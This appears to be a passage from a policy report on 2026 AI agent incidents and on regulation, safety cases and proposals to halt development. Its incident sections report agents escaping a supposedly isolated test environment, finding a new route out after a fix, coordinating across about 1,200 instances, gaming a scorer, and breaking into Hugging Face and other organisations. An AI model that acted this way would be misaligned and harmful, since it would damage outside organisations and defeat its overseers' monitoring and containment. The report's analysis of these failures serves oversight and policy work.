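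Incident counts will not settle the matter. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control means little without the number of tests. Eighty in 8,000 tests would be a rate of 1%, and 80 in 800,000 would be 0.01%. Better monitoring can also raise the count by finding incidents that companies once missed, so a regulator who punished every increase would encourage companies to monitor less carefully.

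The time between an incident and its discovery would be a better measure, because it should get shorter as monitoring improves, even if companies find more incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If developers took days to notice escapes in 2026 and minutes in 2028, that would be good evidence that they had become better at containing their systems, although it would not show how often a truly dangerous model would escape. SB 53 requires incident reports to give the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, so California would have to add the discovery date to its form.

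## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about the safeguards then in place?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The damage was far from catastrophic, but the incidents are a useful test of the dispute over complacency because people at some of these companies were relying on safeguards that did not work. Most of the safeguards were company practices, so the incidents are better evidence about voluntary measures than about law.

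### Nine weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it did not intend to release. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the test in an environment that should have kept the agents off the internet. It also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

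The first warning came on 8 May, when an agent in a training run was given a task that required the internet. It tried to get online and failed. By 26 May other agents had got online, and at about that time a team at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorised access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

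On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents got back onto the internet by a different route. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It also told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it found evidence linking the attack to its agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

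Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its staff were already investigating their own alert when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and that Hugging Face then helped confirm the link. In both accounts, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Part of the problem was poor internal communication. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages, but OpenAI says its incident response leaders still did not appreciate this when they handled the second alert in July.

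### One safeguard made it easier to remove another

OpenAI ran dangerous models without their usual filters because it trusted the test environment to contain them, which looks like risk compensation. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, since a test of hacking ability is pointless if the model refuses to hack. But without them, much more depended on the environment than staff realised.

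OpenAI later measured how much the missing protections might have helped. In a new test, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise surrounding infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records from the attack and found it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI produced these results itself, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Still, the company evidently had safeguards that could have helped and was not using them where it needed them most.

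A barrier that would almost always contain one agent can still fail when a company tests thousands. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. In a hypothetical example, if each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If extra safeguards made each agent 100 times less likely to escape, the chance of at least one escape would fall to about 2%.

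Communication among the agents made the attack worse. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so a weakness that one agent found was soon available to the rest. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had one barrier between the agents and the internet and another between the agents themselves, but both failed together because they depended partly on the same internal service. Sagan warned about this kind of shared failure at nuclear plants.

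Wijk and colleagues also examined why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers. Their written reasoning suggests that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. The problem occurred mostly on tasks that were very hard or impossible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%.

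### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and used AI models to help them read about 1,300 records of agents at work. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. It could also remove any non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the omissions they note.

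The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the safeguards' effectiveness among the questions outside the agreement, along with how well OpenAI investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. The outside inquiry therefore covers the agents in detail but offers very little evidence on whether staff had trusted the test environment too much.

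Wijk and colleagues wanted other companies to invite investigators in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. A reader commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong praised the work but objected that no other industry would call such a report independent. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law to compel companies if necessary.

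The report is still far better than nothing, since without it the public would have had only OpenAI's version. But people who hear that outsiders investigated the attack may wrongly assume that the investigators also checked the company's safeguards.

### Break-ins at other companies' tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had configured wrongly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that staff found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. The timing suggests that the attack on Hugging Face prompted the search. If so, one company's disclosure helped another discover a problem it had missed for months.

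The size of the review matters because a spot check of 10,000 runs, though it sounds thorough, would probably have given false reassurance. If each of the three break-ins happened in a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. A check of 10,000 randomly chosen runs would then have had about an 81% chance of finding none of them.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. It had hired a specialist firm, Irregular, to test the hacking skills of its Muse model, but the same basic mistake occurred. A configuration error gave the model access to the internet, and the model then broke into another company.

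Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a hacking test in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. It is less clear that anyone at Google was relying on a broken barrier, though the test plainly went beyond its limits when it reached three real companies. In July, about two months after the break-ins, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had pointed out that silence from Google, Meta and other developers did not mean that nothing had happened to them.

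| Incident | Safeguard involved | Who noticed | Time until the public knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Isolated test environment and monitoring (company practice) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's role | Training pauses, outside investigation, state lawsuit |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations, in tests since April | Test environments, wrongly configured (company practice) | Anthropic, by reviewing past tests | Three months or more for the earliest tests | Pause in some of its riskier training |
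| Google's Gemini and three companies, May | Limits on a hacking test (company practice) | Unclear; a newspaper's questions led to disclosure | About four months | Google's public account in September |

It can also take a long time for a government to learn of an incident that concerns it. An incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it 12 weeks later, on 10 September.

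No reporting law filled these gaps. According to Mission Local, the incidents at Anthropic and Meta fell outside California's SB 53, as did the attack on Hugging Face. The law would not have warned Australia directly either, because companies send their reports to a California state office. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

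More cases may come to light. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that connected OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of further incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers.

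### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI stopped all work on the prototype on 25 July. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that on 18 August the company said it had strengthened containment, widened its monitoring and slowed some training while it checked whether its safeguards worked. Axios reported that one part of the training had stopped for two weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

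On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. Here, testing led a company to hold back a product before the public could use it. OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions only weeks earlier, so it was willing to treat two models differently when their test results differed.

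However, cancelling a release doesn't address the danger exposed in July. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A company that keeps a dangerous model for its own research still has to contain it, but most safety frameworks developed around the decision to release.

Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. This suggests that safeguards had not made everyone in the industry complacent, although the signers were probably more worried than their colleagues.

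### Anthropic and the case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI to improve more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that recent months had convinced him that investing in safety was not enough, and that safety work needed time to catch up with capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested what more capable agents might do. He warned that within six to 12 months, such agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

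Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, that companies and democratic governments agree to limit the pace of development, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. He did not propose a halt, but he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down. The White House accord later in September included some similar ideas about outside checks.

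On 30 November, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, Anthropic's pause in August and OpenAI's pauses all followed failures.

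Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, and promised to wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to improve future ones. It made these decisions less than two weeks after first selling shares to the public, when investors had good reason to want new products. Mathur reports that Amodei considered a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. By these figures, the delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

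People who favour a halt were unimpressed by the essay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls it a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and that a pause now would give countries time to negotiate one.

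In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous levels once AI systems take over their own improvement. Anthropic's promised slowdown of 14 days per generation would then total 12 weeks.

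Amodei replies to such critics that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that the right choices can make its risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for the much more capable systems it is trying to build. July's incidents involved today's systems, so they cannot settle that disagreement about more capable ones.

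### Officials ask questions

Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success according to Mission Local. California, which had more legal power, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

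Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack if Newsom had not vetoed it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the bill would have allowed work to begin on mandatory audits and on duties to prevent a loss of control. An auditor might well have found that the test environment was weak. But OpenAI's own staff had found a serious compromise on 5 July and restarted the tests within two days, so an annual audit would have helped only if it had led to stricter rules about restarting. The bill also would have required companies to be able to shut down their models, but OpenAI already had that ability and didn't know in time that it needed to use it.

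Asked about the veto, Newsom's office pointed out that he had since signed SB 53 and that the law could be updated. Critics of modest laws expect politicians to cite the laws they passed in this way, even when those laws have just failed to apply. But the state did not rely on that reassurance for long. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published wide-ranging recommendations for new AI legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

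Wiener and the two lawmakers who wrote New York's and Illinois's AI laws were among the people most committed to binding rules, but they were also willing to ask companies for a voluntary agreement. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September they asked the leading developers to negotiate a common pace for development and let outsiders verify it. They said the pact should not replace legislation, which they feared would come too slowly.

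### Were these ordinary security failures?

A sceptic could say that the incidents had little to do with the special dangers of AI. Staff had configured tests badly, and a software service had unknown flaws. Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords and into two others with credentials left in a public repository, methods criminals have long used. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety.

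Much of this is true. It would be a mistake to wait for advances in AI theory before fixing weak passwords, and there is a lot of ordinary security work to do. Mathur reports that Anthropic had searched its own systems and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry.

Each software flaw was ordinary, but the agents' search for flaws was new in its scale and lack of human direction. No one at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to attack it. When staff closed one way out, the agents found another within about a day. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that assigned work to one another, and some that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task.

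The sceptical view is also less reassuring than it may seem. If companies with so much money and expertise cannot get ordinary security right, there is reason to doubt that they can contain systems that automatically search for mistakes. Bonta himself complains that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them carelessly.

### The case that safeguards gave false reassurance

At each stage, a safeguard gave OpenAI's staff a reason to carry on. The test environment made it seem safe to switch off the filters. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, but the people who investigated decided that the test could continue. In July the repair seemed to have solved the problem, so the tests resumed. OpenAI would probably not have run tens of thousands of hacking agents without filters if it hadn't had an environment it believed was isolated. In that sense, the environment was worse than none,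 because it made the tests possible without making them safe.

At about the same time, four developers with published plans, expert staff and large budgets all ran tests that reached real organisations, so it is hard to blame one careless team. The public did not hear about some of these tests for months. Anyone who judged the companies by their safety documents in June would have thought too highly of them.

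This is strong evidence that the safeguards falsely reassured people inside the companies. It is weaker evidence about the public and legislators, because almost nobody outside the companies had heard of the test environments, so few could have been reassured by them. It also does not show that the companies would have been more careful without safeguards. A developer in a hurry might have run the same tests on an ordinary network and never received the alerts that OpenAI ignored.

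### The case that testing gave a useful warning

Defenders of safeguards can point out that the dangerous behaviour appeared in a test and that the most capable model involved was still a prototype. The agents obtained internal data and code at Hugging Face, but they did not shut down a hospital or a power grid. Within weeks, outsiders were reading the agents' reasoning, and other companies had disclosed break-ins of their own. By December, OpenAI had shelved a release and was asking California for a stricter law, and Anthropic had postponed its next model.

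Agents also posed a danger outside testing. In May they had reached the internet during ordinary training, when nobody was measuring their hacking skills. If OpenAI had stopped testing for hacking, agents could still have escaped, and the company would have known less about what they could do. On this view, the July attack did little harm relative to what people learned from it. One of the METR investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

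The weakness in this argument is that OpenAI learned the most important lesson by accident. It had designed the test to measure how well its models could hack, and it learned from a real attack that they would leave the test to do so. Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, caught the intrusion. Discovering a risk by harming an outside company is a poor model for dealing with systems that could do much more damage. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the defenders better, because the tests revealed unauthorised behaviour and the company acted on it before release.

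### What would settle it?

The most useful missing evidence is a record of what OpenAI's staff were thinking when they let the test continue on 27 June and when they restarted the tests on 7 July. If their messages show that they believed the environment was secure, the safeguard led to false confidence. If they doubted it but went ahead to meet a deadline, commercial pressure is the better explanation, and a stricter rule about when to stop would help more than a more secure environment. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine these decisions, but the California lawsuit may lead to the records being disclosed.

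If developers discover the next incident themselves, within minutes, that would show they learned something from what happened in July. The early signs are mixed. In September an outside laboratory, Transluce, described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. KTVU quotes Transluce as saying the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, though Transluce did not confidently attribute them to the company.

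January will also provide some evidence about Anthropic, which postponed its training to meet a higher safety standard but also announced when the training would begin. If its staff are not ready by then and it waits longer, the standard is a real constraint. If the training starts on schedule regardless of what they have found, the delay will have provided six weeks of extra safety work, which is useful but less than a binding standard.

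## Should a partial safeguard be refused, accepted or written differently?

A legislator offered a modest AI bill can vote against it and hold out for a halt, accept it as a start, or amend it to make false reassurance less likely. The choice depends on whether a halt is achievable and worth the drawbacks, and on how much the wording of a rule can change people's behaviour.

### The case for holding out

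The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the most detailed case for a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four courses that governments could take and rated the dangers of each. The four are "Light-Touch", "Off Switch and Halt", a "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide, and "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck rival projects.

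| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

*Barnett and Scher's own judgements. Lock-in means a lasting harmful order, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.*

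Barnett and Scher think developers are on course to build superintelligence with little understanding of how it works and no robust way to control it, and that this would probably lead to human extinction. If they are right, a law that requires tests and safety plans cannot be enough. A test might reveal that a system is dangerous, but neither the company nor the regulator would know how to make it safe. Barnett and Scher also doubt that light regulation can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes important to armies and economies. In the meantime, companies may publish highly capable models that help criminals build weapons.

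*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts the treaty that a halt would need. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By comparison, California's SB 53 imposes duties only above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally repeat that run. People could keep using existing models.

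Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips, since frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries that defied the treaty would face sanctions, and as a last resort other countries might disrupt their AI projects.

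The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues regret but consider necessary. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could match a banned model without asking permission. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

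Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also concede that it would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and would create openings for authoritarian abuse. They want a text ready for when leaders change their minds, and propose to build up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures that help countries trust each other.

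### Is an inadequate rule a harmful one?

MIRI's premises do not imply that light regulation does harm. Barnett and Scher rated a scenario in which governments do little more, not the effect of one modest law. They want researchers to find out which light interventions would slow the race between companies, and how much of private AI development governments should be able to see. The first stage of the draft treaty would also be a partial safeguard.

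Someone who shares MIRI's view therefore still has to weigh a modest bill's side effects against its direct benefit. That view does make it easier to believe the side effects are larger, because if tests hardly reduce the chance of losing control, even slight crowding out would outweigh their benefit.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave a more practical reason for preferring a pause to partial rules. In a discussion of Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), he wrote that rules based on evaluations were at high risk of regulatory capture, which could let the biggest companies carry on while others had to stop. He said his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. A plain pause has fewer details for lobbyists to negotiate.

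Yet Kokotajlo thought some partial rules were better than a pause and easier to pass. At a minimum, he wanted companies to be required to report what their internal systems can do and to publish their reasons for thinking those systems are safe. He argued that publication would at least let everyone see when a company's only reason is that nobody has found evidence of deception.

### What a partial rule can build

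A halt would need inspectors, records and legal powers, and a modest law can create some of them before anyone has agreed to stop.

| What a halt would need | Modest rule that would help to build it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of where the chips are | A register of large computing facilities |
| Inspectors who can tell training from ordinary use | A right to enter data centres and examine their records |
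| Insiders who report secret projects | Protection for whistleblowers |
| A legal power to stop a training run | A requirement for approval before the largest runs |
| A way to decide when development may resume | Independent review of safety cases |

The capacity-building argument supports some modest laws much more strongly than others. SB 53, for example, protects whistleblowers but doesn't give California a register of chips or the power to stop a training run.

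Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he is more hopeful about national regulation than about treaties, because a state that seriously tries to enforce a ban at home can usually deter most people from breaking it. He would make it illegal for a company to take a step that might kill everyone until a neutral party had certified its safety case. The case would have to be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The certifier would not need to control the AI, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building them.

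Partial rules are more likely to work against misuse than against loss of control. Evaluators testing whether a model would help a terrorist need only try as hard as a terrorist could, and the developer can give them better access than the public has. Testing whether a model could escape human control is harder, because evaluators would have to bring out everything it can do, including strategies that no person would think of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) draw this distinction in *Declare and Justify*, although they too work at MIRI. A law that reduced only misuse could save many lives while the argument over a halt continued.

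Modest rules may also give safety researchers more time. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of human-level AI would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Carlsmith expects the first few years of extra safety research to be the most valuable. If they are right, well-timed restraint could help considerably even if it falls well short of MIRI's treaty.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. A company that expects regulation has an interest in helping to choose it, so OpenAI has its own reasons for wanting a law soon. Lehane may still be right that waiting for a perfect law is a mistake, but legislators should look closely at which imperfections he wants them to accept.

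### What a halt would cost

Some developers would try to evade a halt. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leaders stopped and a secret project improved its methods at that rate, it could catch up in a little over two years with a tenth of their computing power, or in about four and a half years with a hundredth. Progress would probably slow during a halt, because fewer people would be doing research, with less equipment. But governments cannot spot a new algorithm the way they can spot a new data centre, and Carlsmith also finds the surveillance they would need frightening. He thinks an agreement based on controlling chips could hold for at least a few years, but doubts it could last for decades.

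Ending a halt could also be dangerous. If methods kept improving threefold a year during a three-year stop on large training runs, developers would restart with the equivalent of 27 times as much computing power. Society would have had no chance to adapt gradually to this backlog, known as an overhang. Carlsmith would rather require proof of safety at each new level of capability than impose one long stop after which the race resumes. Scher and colleagues try to avoid the backlog by restricting research as well, and might lift their halt only after years of successful work on safety problems.

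Somebody would also have to decide who may resume, which could concentrate power. A national regulator can read a company's secrets without passing them to rivals, but Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that an international body with Chinese staff would leak any American safety case it read. Countries could avoid this problem by merging their projects, or one dominant country could impose the rules on the rest, but either would concentrate a great deal of power. Richard Ngo, who also took part in the discussion of Tabarrok's post, feared that the regulation some people think necessary could lead to totalitarianism, or to governments handling AI safety worse than companies would. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

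Delay also has a downside for people alive today, about 0.75% of whom die each year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that safe superintelligence could greatly extend their lives. If we make the extreme assumption that it would abolish death, a year's delay is worthwhile for them only if it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least roughly one percentage point. For someone concerned only with the survival of civilisation, the threshold is about a tenth of a point, which is Carlsmith's rough estimate of the yearly risk from other disasters that superintelligence might prevent.

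On this reasoning, how fast the risk falls matters more than how high it is at the start. Kokotajlo expected a one-year pause to improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Another commenter, who put the total risk at not much more than 10%, thought no measure could improve the odds that much and doubted the proposed ways a pause would help. Neither had data. A proposal for a halt is therefore incomplete unless it describes the safety research people would do during it.

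Carlsmith gives an example in which two rival countries would each rather hold back from racing to build superintelligence if the other did too. In it, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. You would rather race if your rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the danger from 10% to 50%, a large added risk for the sake of winning. Each country then prefers to do what the other does, and restraint can last if both expect it. Many people dismiss a treaty because they assume each country would want to race whatever the other did, which is false in this example. A leader who did not believe in the danger would race anyway, so persuading governments that the risk is real may matter as much as the terms of the treaty.

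### Waiting for a disaster

If the political will for a halt is missing, a terrible accident might create it. Carlsmith expects attitudes to change as AI affects more people's lives and evidence of the danger builds up. Drafting a treaty and training inspectors in case that happens is sensible. Blocking a modest law in the hope that a disaster will bring a stronger one is much harder to defend.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a deadly but survivable AI disaster is 20% without a modest law and 15% with it, and that governments would respond to half of such disasters with a halt. Blocking the law would raise the chance of a halt by this route from 7.5% to 10%, but it would also raise the chance of the disaster by five percentage points, which amounts to two extra disasters for every extra halt.

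The plan also needs a disaster that is large enough to change minds but small enough to recover from, and whose cause people agree on. Such a disaster might come too late. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to halt AI development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control how people use that system as well as the training of new ones. A frightened government also might not choose a halt. After an attack that used AI, the United States might instead take over its AI companies and race ahead, a course that Barnett and Scher rate as high-risk for loss of control, war and lock-in.

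The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that smaller shocks can also change policy. Nobody died, yet the attack contributed to training pauses, a lawsuit and calls for stricter laws, though none of these came close to a halt. The public learned of the attack because the victim announced it. A law that made developers report near misses would produce more such warnings, with far less harm than a catastrophe. People who are waiting for political will therefore have a reason to support at least this kind of modest rule.

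### Declaring what a test assumes

Legislators can also rewrite a modest bill so that fewer people misread it. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is aimed at officials who take a passed test as proof of safety. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, there are three main ones:

- The testers have thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm.
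- The test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails them could not do the real thing by another route.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability, so that it did not fail because they gave it the wrong tools or because it was underperforming on purpose.

Developers also use tests to forecast whether their next model will be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions behind these forecasts, including that a warning sign will appear well before the danger. Suppose a company tests its model after every fourfold increase in training computation, but the dangerous ability needs only three times as much computation as the warning sign. The warning sign and the dangerous ability could then both appear between two tests.

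Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some of these assumptions for misuse, but see no way at present to justify several of them for systems that act on their own. They would keep the tests because the results are useful, but would not let anyone cite them as proof of safety without that justification. They would also have the law stop development when a company could not justify its assumptions. Applied strictly today, this rule could amount to a halt. A legislature could require the disclosure without the stop, but officials would then know how little a test had proved and be unable to act on it.

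Even well-supported results apply only to certain uses. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that developers supply evidence of what a system can do and where it fails, and that deployers show that this evidence applies to their setting. For example, a hospital could rely on tests of a general chatbot only after showing that its patients and staff would use the system in a similar way.

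### Safety cases that expire

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can challenge. For example, a developer might claim that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon because it lacks the knowledge, because filters block the answers, or because staff would notice the attempt and cut off the user. Each of these claims needs different evidence, so a test of the model's knowledge is irrelevant if the developer relies on the filters.

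On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions.) OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor.

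This proposal moves the check from release to training, which matters because OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet during training in May. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure the guidelines would be enough but thought following them fully would put the company "miles ahead" of existing practice.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. It names OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as possible reviewers. Outsiders have good reason to want an independent reviewer, because the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft began by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

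Even a good safety case goes out of date as users find new ways around a model's refusals or the developer connects it to new tools. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under European rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise them if further training changes what a model can do or new connections increase the risk.

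Such a review leaves the old report in force if the company decides that nothing important has changed. With an expiry date, permission to use the model lapses unless the developer makes its case again. This prevents officials from relying on old evidence merely because nobody has reviewed it. But an overworked regulator might renew every case automatically, or force a useful service to close because of late paperwork.

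### Deciding in advance when to stop

Safety frameworks already tie a company's precautions to specified AI capabilities. These triggers are meant to restrain developers, who find it easier to promise caution before they have a valuable product than to exercise it afterwards. A good trigger is something staff can observe, and it includes instructions for what to do when they are unsure.

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the Hugging Face attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), an automated monitor alerts the safety, security and research teams to likely breaches of critical security boundaries. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff had investigated an alert and let the test continue. The new rule makes pausing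 the default, so staff need a reason to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

A company can still abandon its own trigger, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, and competition gives it a reason to do so. Shared or legally binding triggers would reduce that pressure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal to make developers show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. But OpenAI has not settled where the limit lies or how a developer would pass the check, and no company can be in breach until someone does.

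### Who tests, and who hears about failures

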